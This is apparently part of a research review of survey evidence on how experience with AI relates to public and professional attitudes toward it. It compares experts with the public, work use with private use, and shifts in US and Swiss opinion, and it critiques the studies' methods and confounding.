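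People did not accept AI surgery more readily than AI driving, contrary to a related prediction that they would because patients already hand surgery over to someone else. On this evidence, the claim about "contempt" is an interesting but weakly supported hypothesis. People were also usually less willing to use these systems themselves than to support them as public policy, but that reluctance does not depend on whether they perform the task.

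These surveys took place before the public had chatbots. In 2018 and 2020, everyday use of AI mostly meant recommendations and voice assistants, which people barely noticed or used for small tasks. Someone who now drafts contracts with an AI model has much closer experience of a machine doing their own work, so the Horowitz results are a poor guide to how they feel.

### AI specialists

If experience makes people favourable towards AI, those who build and study it, an extreme case of professional exposure, should be especially favourable. Pew Research Center compared AI experts with the public in 2024, surveying 1,013 experts and 5,410 US adults from a randomly recruited panel (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences and emailing those living in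 the United States. It did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the results describe only the experts who replied.

| Pew, 2024 | US public (%) | AI experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24 | 76 |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 43 | 15 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23 | 73 |
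| Highly concerned about job losses | 56 | 25 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57 | 37 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66 | 70 |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55 | 55 |

The 52-percentage-point gap between experts and the public in expecting a personal benefit is far larger than any gap between ordinary users and non-users in the surveys above. A third of the public said they were unsure, but among people who took a position, experts were still more than twice as likely to expect a benefit.

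Roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the experts who replied were men, judging from Pew's separate figures for each sex, and men are more favourable to AI. If the experts had been half men and half women, about 73 per cent would have expected to benefit, instead of 76 per cent. Sex therefore accounts for very little of the gap.

*Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same report, found that 98 per cent of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Even among people who had tried one, 61 per cent of experts found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33 per cent of the public. This may be because experts write better prompts, have jobs in which chatbots are more useful, or expected more from the start.

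In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, a German team (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,100 members of the public in Germany and 119 academic AI researchers, most of them also in Germany, weigh AI's risks against its benefits. Both groups rated statements from the same set of 71, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100.

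Specialists rated the scenarios as less risky than the public did (19 against 35), more beneficial (15 against −5) and better overall (−4 against −20), though both groups' overall ratings were slightly negative. The differences are small relative to the disagreement within each group, which Brauner and colleagues attribute to the wide range of scenarios.

They then estimated how much people's ratings of risk and benefit each accounted for their overall rating. Among the public, the weights were −0.361 for risk and 0.703 for benefit, so risk counted about half as much as benefit. Among specialists, the weights were −0.195 and 0.623, so risk counted about a third as much. These weights describe differences between people, while the team's earlier ones described differences between scenarios.

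Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity may lower the influence of risk on specialists' judgements, but the difference in weights explains almost none of the gap in overall ratings. The specialists' model gives a rating of about −10 for someone who sees neither risk nor benefit in AI, while the public's model gives about −4. If the public kept its own ratings of risk and benefit but combined them using the specialists' model, its average overall rating would be −20, the same as its actual average. The two groups' overall ratings differ because specialists see less risk and more benefit.

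Specialists also separated risk from benefit more clearly. People who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, but this link was weaker among specialists (r = −0.30) than among the public (r = −0.64). This is consistent with the idea that people with little experience rely on a general feeling about AI, and do so less as they learn more.

The specialists were more negative than the public on some subjects. They gave "divides society" an overall rating of −78, compared with −40 from the public, and they saw more risk in AI that knows everything about them. They rated the benefit of AI that independently writes scientific articles at −20, while the public rated it at 9. Writing articles is part of these researchers' job, so their answer fits Horowitz and colleagues' idea that people resist automating what they do themselves. But this is one statement out of 71, and only about 25 specialists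 rated each statement.

### Knowledge, career choice and a stake in the result

Specialists might be more favourable toward AI because they know more about it, because people who already liked it chose to work on it, or because they gain if it succeeds.

Knowledge probably explains some of the difference. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, specialists were far more doubtful than the public that AI would destroy humanity within ten years (an average likelihood rating of −76 against −20), and people who work on these systems may well have reasons for that. But knowledge does not remove every worry. In Pew's survey, experts were as worried as the public about bias and inaccurate information, and more likely to expect job losses among truck drivers (62 per cent against 33 per cent).

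Other studies conflict on how knowledge of AI relates to attitudes toward it. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Palm and colleagues cite German surveys by Said and colleagues, in which people who knew more about AI saw less risk and more benefit.

Career choice is harder to assess, because neither Pew nor Brauner and colleagues asked specialists what they thought of AI before they entered the field. It very likely plays some part, since few people spend years on a technology they expect to do harm. The differences between men and women also suggest that a career in AI does not override what people bring to it. Among Pew's experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22 and 12 per cent among the public. The odds ratio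 is about 3 among experts and 2 among the public, so the sexes are further apart in the group with more experience. If experience simply taught people how good AI is, men's and women's views should be closer inside the field than outside it.

Pew's comparison of AI experts by employer is the best available evidence on whether a stake in the outcome matters. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Both groups research or work on AI, so expertise alone does not produce confidence in the firms. University experts are close to the public on this question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about six in ten US adults lacked confidence in the companies in February 2026.

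University and company experts differ in a similar way on personal control. Nearly half of each group said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, but 61 per cent of university experts wanted more control, against 50 per cent of company experts. Pew's figures are consistent with several explanations. Company staff may be more relaxed because their salaries depend on AI, or because they know more about what firms do to prevent harm. It is just as possible that people who distrust the firms stay in universities.

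In Germany, Brauner and colleagues surveyed academic researchers, who still saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did, so a company salary cannot explain the difference. Academics have a stake in AI through grants and reputation, but their incentive is weaker than that of someone who works for an AI company. I expect career choice to explain a good part of the remaining difference, though neither survey can confirm this.

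### The limits of statistical controls

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, compared people who had used generative AI with people who had not, using answers from 4,538 members of the public in Pew's 2024 survey to a five-point question about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. They adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, region, political ideology and whether people lived in a metropolitan area.

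Users were still more positive, with a coefficient of −0.539 on a scale where lower numbers mean a better expected effect, or an odds ratio of about 1.7. If 15 per cent of non-users expected a positive effect, the model would predict about 23 per cent among otherwise similar users. Rafe and Das call the estimate non-causal because their data are equally consistent with AI use making people optimistic and with optimistic people taking up AI. They did not apply Pew's survey weights in this model, so the estimate describes the sample better than the country.

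Adjustment works only for differences that a survey measures. Suppose 100 women of the same age, education and income live in the same city. Fifty are curious about new technology, and 40 of them use a chatbot. The other fifty are wary, and 10 of them use one. Whether or not they use it, 70 per cent of the curious women and 30 per cent of the wary women view AI favourably. As a result, 31 of the 50 users and 19 of the 50 non-users view AI favourably, a gap of 24 percentage points, even though the chatbot has changed nobody's mind. Adjusting for age, sex and education does not reduce the gap, because the women do not differ on any of them.

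Real non-users describe differences of this kind. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked Americans who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons why. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. Fewer than a third said not knowing how to use one was a major reason. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start in the next 12 months. People can invent reasons after the fact, and lack of interest is not the same as dislike, but these answers suggest that attitudes keep many people from using AI. Rafe and Das had no measure of interest to adjust for.

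Leaving out an ordinary characteristic such as age can also make the gap between users and non-users look larger or smaller than it is. Palm and colleagues' model does not include age. In Pew's 2026 survey, adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm them and society. If the same was true of Palm and colleagues' sample, their users were younger than their non-users and tended to be more pessimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to use. The real gap between otherwise similar users and non-users would then be wider than the one they reported.

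Palm and colleagues did adjust for something closer to curiosity, by including trust in science, support for caution, and support for letting Silicon Valley innovate freely. The gap between users and non-users remained, which makes it harder to attribute to general enthusiasm for technology. But they measured each of those attitudes with a single question, so the adjustment will have missed some enthusiasm.

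Controlling for more attitudes creates a different problem. If a good experience with ChatGPT makes someone more willing to let Silicon Valley innovate, holding that willingness constant removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Whether to control for an attitude depends on whether it formed before or after the person first used AI, and a survey that measures both on the same day does not record the order.

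## Surveys that compare work with private life

More Americans use AI in private life than at work. In the summer of 2026, 68 per cent of US adults used it for personal purposes and 44 per cent of employed adults used it for their jobs, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers release about a survey its researchers led. Among employed adults, 31 per cent said their job requires it.

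The team questioned 5,154 people online through a market research company, using quotas and weights to match the population. The sample was not random, and people who take online surveys probably use AI more than others. Estimates of AI use at work also vary a lot between surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38 per cent of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks in February 2026. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, puts workplace use of AI at 55 per cent in November 2025. NORC counted occasional use and did not limit its question to chatbots, which may explain much of the difference.

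Many people use AI both at home and at work, which makes the two hard to compare. If 680 out of 1,000 employed adults use AI privately and 440 use it at work, then between 120 and 440 of them do both. If the number is near 440, hardly anyone uses AI only at work, and a survey would need thousands of respondents to learn what such people think.

### Decisions that affect people's lives

Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would leave any of five decisions entirely to AI: whom to hire, whom to lend to, which students a college admits, which prisoners get parole, and who goes first for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 per cent said AI should play no part. More people would let AI assist, 34 per cent with hiring and 26 per cent with parole.

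The release gives these answers for all adults together, so they do not show whether people who use AI at work are more accepting than people who use it at home. They do limit how accepting the roughly 27 per cent of adults who use AI every day can be. Even if everyone who would let AI make the final hiring decision were a daily user, they would be at most 37 per cent of daily users, so more than six in ten daily users must reject the idea.

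Frequent users of AI are almost as likely to worry about it as everyone else. Half of all adults said they were worried about AI, compared with 48 per cent of daily users, which implies about 51 per cent among the rest. Palm and colleagues also found that users and non-users differed much less in worry than in support.

Among daily users of AI, 82 per cent said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59 per cent of all adults. But when the researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49 per cent right and the public got 48 per cent, about what guessing would achieve on a true-or-false test. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor, concluded that using AI seems to raise confidence faster than knowledge. It is also possible that confident people are quicker to take up AI.

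### Few surveys measure both exposures

Very few surveys measure work and private exposure to AI in the same people, and those that do rarely report attitudes separately for each. NORC asked 1,090 adults how often they used AI in everyday life and how often at work, but broke down their trust and outlook only by everyday use.

| Private use of AI, November 2025 | Some or a lot of trust in AI's information (%) | AI will make US society better (%) | AI will make US society worse (%) |
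|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80 | 66 | 31 |
| Weekly | 73 | 50 | 47 |
| Occasional | 56 | 30 | 63 |
| Never | 20 | 19 | 65 |

The biggest gap in trust, 36 percentage points, is between people who never use AI privately and those who use it occasionally. But occasional users are almost as likely as non-users to think AI will make society worse. Pessimism is much less common only among people who use AI weekly or daily. Someone who tries a chatbot a few times may find that its answers are usually fine without changing their mind about how AI will affect society.

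NORC interprets the trust figures as a sign that trust and use reinforce each other. That may be right, but a one-time survey can't establish it. The "never" row also includes anyone who uses AI at work but not at home, so it combines people who have no experience with chatbots and people who may use one for hours a day.

In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 71 per cent of US parents who use AI tools at least daily would probably or definitely let AI monitor their child's phone and messages, compared with 17 per cent of parents who never use AI. For tutoring in core school subjects, the figures were 69 and 14 per cent. These gaps of 54 and 55 points are about as large as the one between AI specialists and the public on personal benefit.

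YouGov also asked workers about AI in management. Sixty-one per cent definitely would not let AI decide whether they or a coworker is laid off, 49 per cent ruled out AI decisions on raises and promotions, and 31 per cent ruled out AI that assigns their tasks and schedule. These figures cover all workers, so they can't be compared with the parents' answers to see whether using AI matters as much at work as at home.

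Large official surveys have the opposite limitation. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) draws on the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which asked people whether they use AI "at work", so a nurse who uses ChatGPT only at home would give the same answer as one who has never used it.

### One hundred uses of AI

Eriksson and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They recruited 589 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the population on sex, age and political affiliation. Their list of 100 items included personal and organisational uses, as well as 20 ways of treating an AI system, such as thanking it or deleting it.

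Each participant saw 12 uses, drawn at random from either the personal or the organisational half of the list. They first rated their experience with each one from 1 (strongly disagree that they had any) to 5. They then ticked whichever of five descriptions applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. Last, they rated how acceptable the use was from 1 to 7. At the end of the survey, they also reported how much personal experience they had of using AI in general.

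The 0.22 correlation between experience and acceptance comes from that general question. Because people had rated different uses, the researchers compared each person's average rating with the whole sample's average for the same 12 uses. They registered their prediction of a positive link before collecting the data, so they are less likely to have found it by trying many analyses.

For each use, they then calculated the correlation between people's experience with it and how acceptable they found it. The median correlation was 0.34 for personal uses, 0.21 for organisational uses and 0.22 for ways of treating AI. Experience is therefore associated with about 12 per cent of the variation in acceptance for a typical personal use, and about 4 per cent for a typical organisational one.

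On average, the five descriptions accounted for 43.9 per cent of the link between experience of a use and acceptance of it, with a margin of error from 30.1 to 57.7 per cent. People with more experience of a use were more likely to call it beneficial and less likely to call it risky, dishonest or unnatural, and people who saw it that way found it more acceptable. Among people who chose the same descriptions, a little over half of the link remained. These figures are based on a correlation, and they would look much the same if people first decided that a use was acceptable and then chose descriptions to match.

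The gap between 0.34 and 0.21 is weak evidence that private experience improves attitudes more than experience with organisations does. Eriksson and colleagues stress how similar the results were across domains, and they report no test of whether the two figures differ. About 295 people rated each half of the list, so roughly 70 rated each use. With 70 people, a correlation of 0.21 has a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.42. The medians are steadier than any single correlation, but they come from two different groups of people, since nobody rated both kinds of use.

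The difference in wording between the two experience questions is a bigger problem. Few people will say "I personally do this" about a personal use and then call it unacceptable, and anyone who objects to AI dating profiles is unlikely to have made one. The organisational question asked only about "direct experience", which involves less choice and is less indicative of the respondent's own views. Even if experience changed nobody's mind, this difference in wording could produce a stronger correlation between experience and acceptance for personal uses.

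Most participants also had little or no experience with most of the uses. Based on the averages published by Eriksson and colleagues, mean experience was 1.60 out of 5 across the 40 personal uses and 1.82 across the 40 organisational uses. Only two of the 80 uses, automated customer service and help with office tasks, averaged above the midpoint of 3.

The correlations between experience and acceptability for unfamiliar uses may have nothing to do with actual experience. The item on AI that decides whether to launch nuclear bombs averaged 1.25 for experience, and presumably nobody in the sample had any. Differences between people on that item must come mostly from some choosing "disagree" where others chose "strongly disagree". A person who avoids the ends of scales will probably also answer 2 on acceptability where others answer 1, and that habit alone would create a positive correlation.

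Only ten of the 40 organisational uses concern the workplace, and most of those involve managing people, such as monitoring them or setting their pay. Experience averaged 2.56 for the ten workplace uses and 1.57 for the other 30. Eriksson and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could calculate the correlation for the workplace uses alone, but it would be imprecise with so few people per use.

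Across the 40 uses in each domain, people tended to be more accepting of the uses they had encountered more (correlations from 0.68 to 0.73). Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which acceptable uses spread and then become more acceptable. Using AI to hire without human review is an exception. People reported more experience with it (2.31) than with using AI to plan social events (2.06), but rated it far less acceptable (2.73 against 5.67). Employers can spread a use of AI whether or not applicants approve of it, so the first half of the loop depends on people having a choice.

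### Higher standards at work

The same person may also judge the same tool differently at work and in private life. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed English-speaking adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in September 2024. They asked how important accurate output from AI tools is, once for work and once for personal life.

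Of the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1 per cent said that accuracy was extremely important at work, and 8.8 per cent said the same of private life. Including those who answered "very important" raised the figures to 67.0 and 32.9 per cent. Because the same people answered both questions, differences between office workers and everyone else cannot explain the gap. Twenty-nine people gave the top answer only for work, and three gave it only for private life.

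Missing answers weaken Besanson and Todeschini's survey, and the figures for them are inconsistent. They recruited 300 people and report that about 14 per cent skipped each of the two questions. At most about 28 per cent could then have skipped one or the other, but they report 43 per cent. They also did not define "accurate". Some people were probably thinking of a contract when they answered about work and a film recommendation when they answered about home. If so, the gap reflects the task as much as the setting.

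If people judge AI against their own standards, the same mistake should reduce their goodwill toward it more at work than at home. Someone might be satisfied with a chatbot that gets one figure in twenty wrong when planning a holiday but infuriated by it when doing the payroll. Good experiences would then build acceptance more slowly at work. Besanson and Todeschini did not ask how people react to errors, but they cite relevant experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes abandoned it for less accurate human forecasters. Skitka and colleagues found that people who were accountable for accuracy checked automated advice more carefully. People are more often accountable for accuracy at work, so they may both find more errors there and mind them more.

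People who relied more heavily on AI for their jobs were less likely to demand more accuracy at work than at home. The abstract also links experience with AI to stricter standards at work, but the coefficient for experience in the model is −0.18 with a standard error of 0.49, which does not differ significantly from zero.

Respondents did not depend more on AI where they held it to higher standards. Losing AI apps would significantly affect the private lives of 34.1 per cent, by their own account, while 15.3 per cent said the same about losing AI tools at work. The question about private life mentioned navigation apps, so the higher figure partly reflects dependence on those.

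### Years in a job are not experience with AI

Some studies of professionals use "experience" in a different sense. In *Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust*, Schulz, Kee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 gastroenterologists, who treat diseases of the digestive system, in ten Asia-Pacific countries and regions. The doctors read about AI that finds growths in the bowel, AI that classifies them, and AI that removes them.

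Doctors with more experience expected less risk. On a seven-point scale, the average risk rating was 4.58 for those with under five years in the specialty and 3.51 for those with over twenty. Doctors with more than ten years of experience were also somewhat more willing to accept AI, but experience accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in acceptance not explained by other factors.

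Schulz and colleagues compared doctors by years of practice, not by whether they had ever used AI. A summary might report the result as "experienced clinicians accept AI more readily", which a reader could easily take as evidence that using AI builds acceptance. Years in the field do mean contact with AI for an AI specialist, but a gastroenterologist could have practised for twenty years without any, or have trained last year on a machine that highlights growths on the screen.

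Seniority could also explain these attitudes, for reasons unrelated to having used AI. A consultant who has done thousands of colonoscopies can confidently overrule a bad AI suggestion and probably worries less about being replaced. A junior doctor may fear never learning to spot growths without AI.

### Chosen and required use

Taken at face value, the Rutgers figures mean that seven in ten people who use AI for work (31 out of 44) say they have to. A survey by Omni Calculator, a company that runs online calculators, suggests compulsion is less common. It found that 22 per cent of workers had official AI tools that their employer expected them to use, while 42 per cent had approved tools that were optional. Some of the difference may come from the wording. For example, a freelance translator could say her job requires AI because her clients' deadlines assume it, although no boss has ordered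 her to use it.

Required use is also more common among senior staff, who may like AI for other reasons. Omni Calculator found that 36 per cent of senior leaders had AI tools they were expected to use, compared with 19 per cent of staff who manage nobody. Employers may also influence how people divide their use between work and personal tasks. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that 76 per cent of employed AI users with an employer-paid subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38 per cent of those on free versions. Epoch AI notes that either employers or workers could be behind the difference.

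It is hard to find surveys, even from 2025 and 2026, that compare the attitudes of people who must use AI with those of people who choose to. Trade and Industry Development's *59% of Workers Expect Employers to Use AI to Cut Jobs* comes closest with a hypothetical question, describing workers as divided over how they would feel if their employer required them to use AI every day. People are often wrong about how they will feel, though, and the stockbrokers mentioned earlier came to see a required system more negatively over time.

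There is better evidence on what people do under a mandate. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many people used the assistant for the first time as a result. But queries per person clustered at the target, and 31 per cent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

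The company later changed its incentives and cut the target to 100, starting in some branches before others. Gong and colleagues compared branches and estimated that the change reduced queries by 30 per cent. About nine tenths of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries, and any change in genuine work queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7 per cent.

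Most surveys measure experience with AI by how often people use it, which is unreliable where employers set quotas. An employee who pastes the same question fifty times on the last day of the month to meet a quota would report frequent use but would have learned nothing from most of it. If many such people answer a survey, the link between frequent use and favourable attitudes will look weaker than it is among people who use AI in earnest.

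Gong and colleagues recorded behaviour but not attitudes. Because the branches changed their targets at different times, questionnaires in each branch before and after the change could have shown whether lighter pressure made staff like the assistant more.

### Fear for one's job

The job-threat theory predicts that people who see AI do their tasks become more afraid for their jobs. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* found that 52 per cent of workers already felt worried about how workplaces may use AI in future, and 36 per cent felt hopeful.

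The most detailed evidence on the link with use comes from Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed 25,146 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Respondents estimated the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that they would lose their job because of generative AI within two years. The average was 20 per cent.

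The abstract gives that figure for workers "regardless of whether they use the technology at work", which is easy to misread as meaning that the two groups gave the same estimate. On average, people who used AI at work put the chance at 25 per cent, and those who did not put it at 18 per cent. A minority of very worried people raises both averages, since 53 per cent of non-users and 40 per cent of users put their risk below 5 per cent.

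The two groups may not be strictly comparable. Hartley and colleagues asked users the question from the second wave onwards but asked non-users only in March 2026. If they pooled the users' answers from all those waves, the 7-point gap partly reflects a change over time.

Among people who use AI at work, those who used it more thought they were more likely to lose their job, by 3.2 percentage points for each extra ten hours a week, after adjustment for broad occupation, age, sex, race and education. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, which at that rate would account for only 1.6 points of the 7-point gap between users and non-users. The rest may come from a rise in worry when people first use AI, but more of it probably comes from the kinds of jobs in which people use it.

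Users with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming (16.9 per cent against 12.8 per cent) and for designing technology (18.9 against 12.9), but less likely to use it for writing (33.9 against 48.5). Hartley and colleagues infer that people who watch AI do the core of their job learn that it could replace them, while people who use it for drafting see it as an assistant. But programmers have also read a lot about AI and programming jobs, and might be just as frightened if they had never used AI.

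Gallup found the same pattern with a different question. In most of its surveys between 2023 and early 2026, about 3 or 4 per cent of US workers thought it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, and frequent AI users were more than twice as likely to think so as other workers. The link disappeared among employees with well-structured management, which suggests that the fear depends partly on what people expect their employer to do with AI. Enthusiasm and fear can also coexist. ADP Research, part of a payroll company, found in its 2025 global workforce survey that workers' attitudes to AI depended more on familiarity than on demographics, and it reported higher engagement and less stress among workers more familiar with AI.

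Job losses so far do not match workers' fears. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations that AI could affect more with those it could affect less, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found no statistically significant change in job postings or in moves out of employment. One alternative measure, based on how people use AI, did show fewer postings in exposed occupations. The workers could still be right, because they were asked about the next two years and the data on job losses end in November 2025.

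Hartley and colleagues warn that firms in trouble may push staff to use AI to produce more with fewer people. They raise this as a problem for measuring job losses, but it applies equally to measuring fear of job loss. Cost cutting at a company could lead an employee both to use AI more and to worry more about redundancy, even if using AI did not cause the worry. Workers who already feel threatened may also take up AI to keep pace with colleagues. An experiment that assigns AI use at random, such as the one Haslberger and colleagues ran in Britain, avoids both problems.

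Hartley and colleagues also do not compare private use with work use. They asked people whether they had ever used generative AI and, separately, whether they used it for their job, so their March 2026 answers should include people who had used it but not for work. If those people are as calm as workers who have never used AI, the fear probably comes from seeing it in one's own job. If they are as afraid as people who use it for work, knowing what AI can do may be enough to cause the fear.

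## Change in whole populations as use spread

Public opinion of AI in the United States worsened as more people used it, the opposite of what we would expect if using AI made people like it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 33 per cent of adults had used a chatbot in August 2024 and that 49 per cent used one in February 2026. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

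These figures come from repeated cross-sections, surveys that put the same question to a new sample each time. They can show that a country's opinion changed, but not which people changed their minds or whether those people had started using AI in between.

### Concern in the United States

| US adults | More concerned than excited (%) | More excited than concerned (%) | Heard a lot about AI (%) | Use or have used ChatGPT (%) |
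|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 18 | – | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 15 | 26 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 10 | 33 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 11 | 40 | 23 |
| 2025 | 50 | 10 | 47 | 34 |
| 2026 | 52 | 9 | 48 | 44 |

The ChatGPT figures come from separate surveys, up to six months earlier in the same year.

Almost the whole rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT was only weeks old at the start, and 18 per cent of adults had used it by July 2023. Their experience alone could have raised national concern by 14 points only if more than three in four of them had become mostly concerned within eight months. This is very unlikely because users are usually less worried than non-users. Over the next three years the share using ChatGPT more than doubled, while concern stayed between 50 and 52 per cent.

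Changes in wording probably explain little of this. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks and later versions dropped the description, but the answers in 2021 and 2022 are almost identical. The chatbot question changed more, from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot in 2024 to whether they "ever use" one in 2026. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have said yes to the first question and probably no to the second. The share of Americans with some experience of chatbots has therefore probably risen by more than 16 points.

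People who had more contact with AI were still less concerned about it than others in 2025. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults that June for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Among those who said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, 42 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with 45 per cent of people with moderate contact and 62 per cent of those with the least. But even among the heaviest users, only 16 per cent were more excited than concerned.

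That breakdown gives a rough idea of how much the spread of AI could have improved opinion if contact with AI causes the whole 20-point gap in concern between the heaviest and lightest users. From December 2022 to February 2026, the share of adults reporting contact several times a day rose from 28 to 36 per cent, and the share with the least contact fell from 44 to 34 per cent. Applying the 2025 levels of concern to those shares gives national figures of about 52 per cent in 2022 and 50 per cent in 2026. Even an effect that large would have lowered concern by only 2 points, which a run of bad news could easily hide.

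ChatGPT use may be a better measure of experience, because people often don't know when they are dealing with AI. ChatGPT use grew by 26 points between July 2023 and February 2026. If using it lowered the chance of being mostly concerned by 20 points, national concern should have fallen by about 5 points. Surveys of this size have margins of error under 2 points, so a fall that large should have been visible. Either the effect of use is much smaller than the gap between users and non-users, or something else raised concern by about as much as use lowered it. National totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

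People may also like chatbots without coming to view AI more favourably. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 30 per cent of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent thought they hurt it. In the same survey, 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent expected it to be good. Mutz's work on personal experience would predict this, since people can find a chatbot useful without changing their view of the country's future.

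### Young adults

In recent years, concern about AI has grown most among adults under 30, the age group most likely to use chatbots (66 per cent do). McClain and Park report that the share of this group who were more concerned than excited was 42 per cent in 2023, 39 per cent in 2024, 47 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in 2026, the first time it was a majority. Among people aged 50 to 64, of whom 42 per cent use chatbots, the share fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026.

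A single year's figure for one age group is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 4 points for under-30s in 2025. But the 16-point rise in two years and the 12-point fall among the older group are both far too large to be sampling error.

Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT use rose in every age group except the under-30s, whose use was already high. Their concern about AI still rose by 8 points, so it would be a mistake to conclude that using chatbots turned them against AI. Experience may have contributed gradually. Under-30s are about as likely to think that chatbots hurt their creativity as that they help it, while older adults more often think that they help. But these surveys do not show whether the young people who use chatbots most are the ones who became worried.

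### Other American polls

A second series, from Gallup and Bentley University, moved differently. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The fall would be expected if use made people more favourable, but the later rise came while use was still growing. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults aged 18 to 29 took the negative view in 2026.

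The two series measure different things, which may be why one improved for two years while the other stayed flat. Gallup asks people to weigh AI's harm against its good, and 52 per cent said in 2026 that the two were equal. The other series measures feelings, and someone can become more worried about a technology without deciding that it does more harm than good.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes use rising while opinion worsened. In its March 2026 survey, 55 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, and 34 per cent expected more good. Quinnipiac compares these answers only with those from April 2025, while the other two series go back to 2023 or earlier. Both show American opinion no better in 2026 than in 2023, but they differ on how it changed in between.

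### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Baumann and colleagues asked the Swiss public the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. A polling company surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and a different group of 1,488 in July and August 2023. It set quotas for age, gender and language region, and also weighted the answers to match the population on education and political orientation.

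Respondents first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and makes decisions or predictions. They considered seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, they rated how acceptable it would be for AI to decide, from "not acceptable at all" to "definitely acceptable", and chose one of four levels of human control.

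| Average across the seven decisions | Early 2022 (%) | Mid-2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **How acceptable is it for AI to decide?** | | |
| Not acceptable at all | 24 | 30 |
| Rather unacceptable | 23 | 22 |
| Neutral | 15 | 16 |
| Rather acceptable | 23 | 21 |
| Definitely acceptable | 13 | 10 |
| **Who should decide?** | | |
| Only a human | 18 | 26 |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42 | 41 |
| AI, with a human checking | 30 | 26 |
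| AI alone | 8 | 7 |

The biggest change was in the share of people who wanted no AI involvement, which rose by more than two fifths. Average acceptance fell slightly, from about 2.8 to 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most people still wanted humans and AI to share the work, though this group shrank from 72 per cent in 2022 to 67 per cent in 2023.

The paper reports a significant decrease for four of the seven decisions in the caption to its main chart, but for five in the text. The share who found AI "definitely acceptable" fell for all seven.

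Baumann and colleagues also argue that the boom in generative AI widened existing divides. For example, university graduates' views stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. The averages across all seven decisions only weakly support this claim. Graduates scored 0.04 points above people with higher vocational education in 2022 and 0.15 above them in 2023, but this increase of 0.11 is only about 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The evidence on gender is similarly weak. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five decisions and men's in only one, but averaged over the seven decisions, men and women did not differ significantly in either year.

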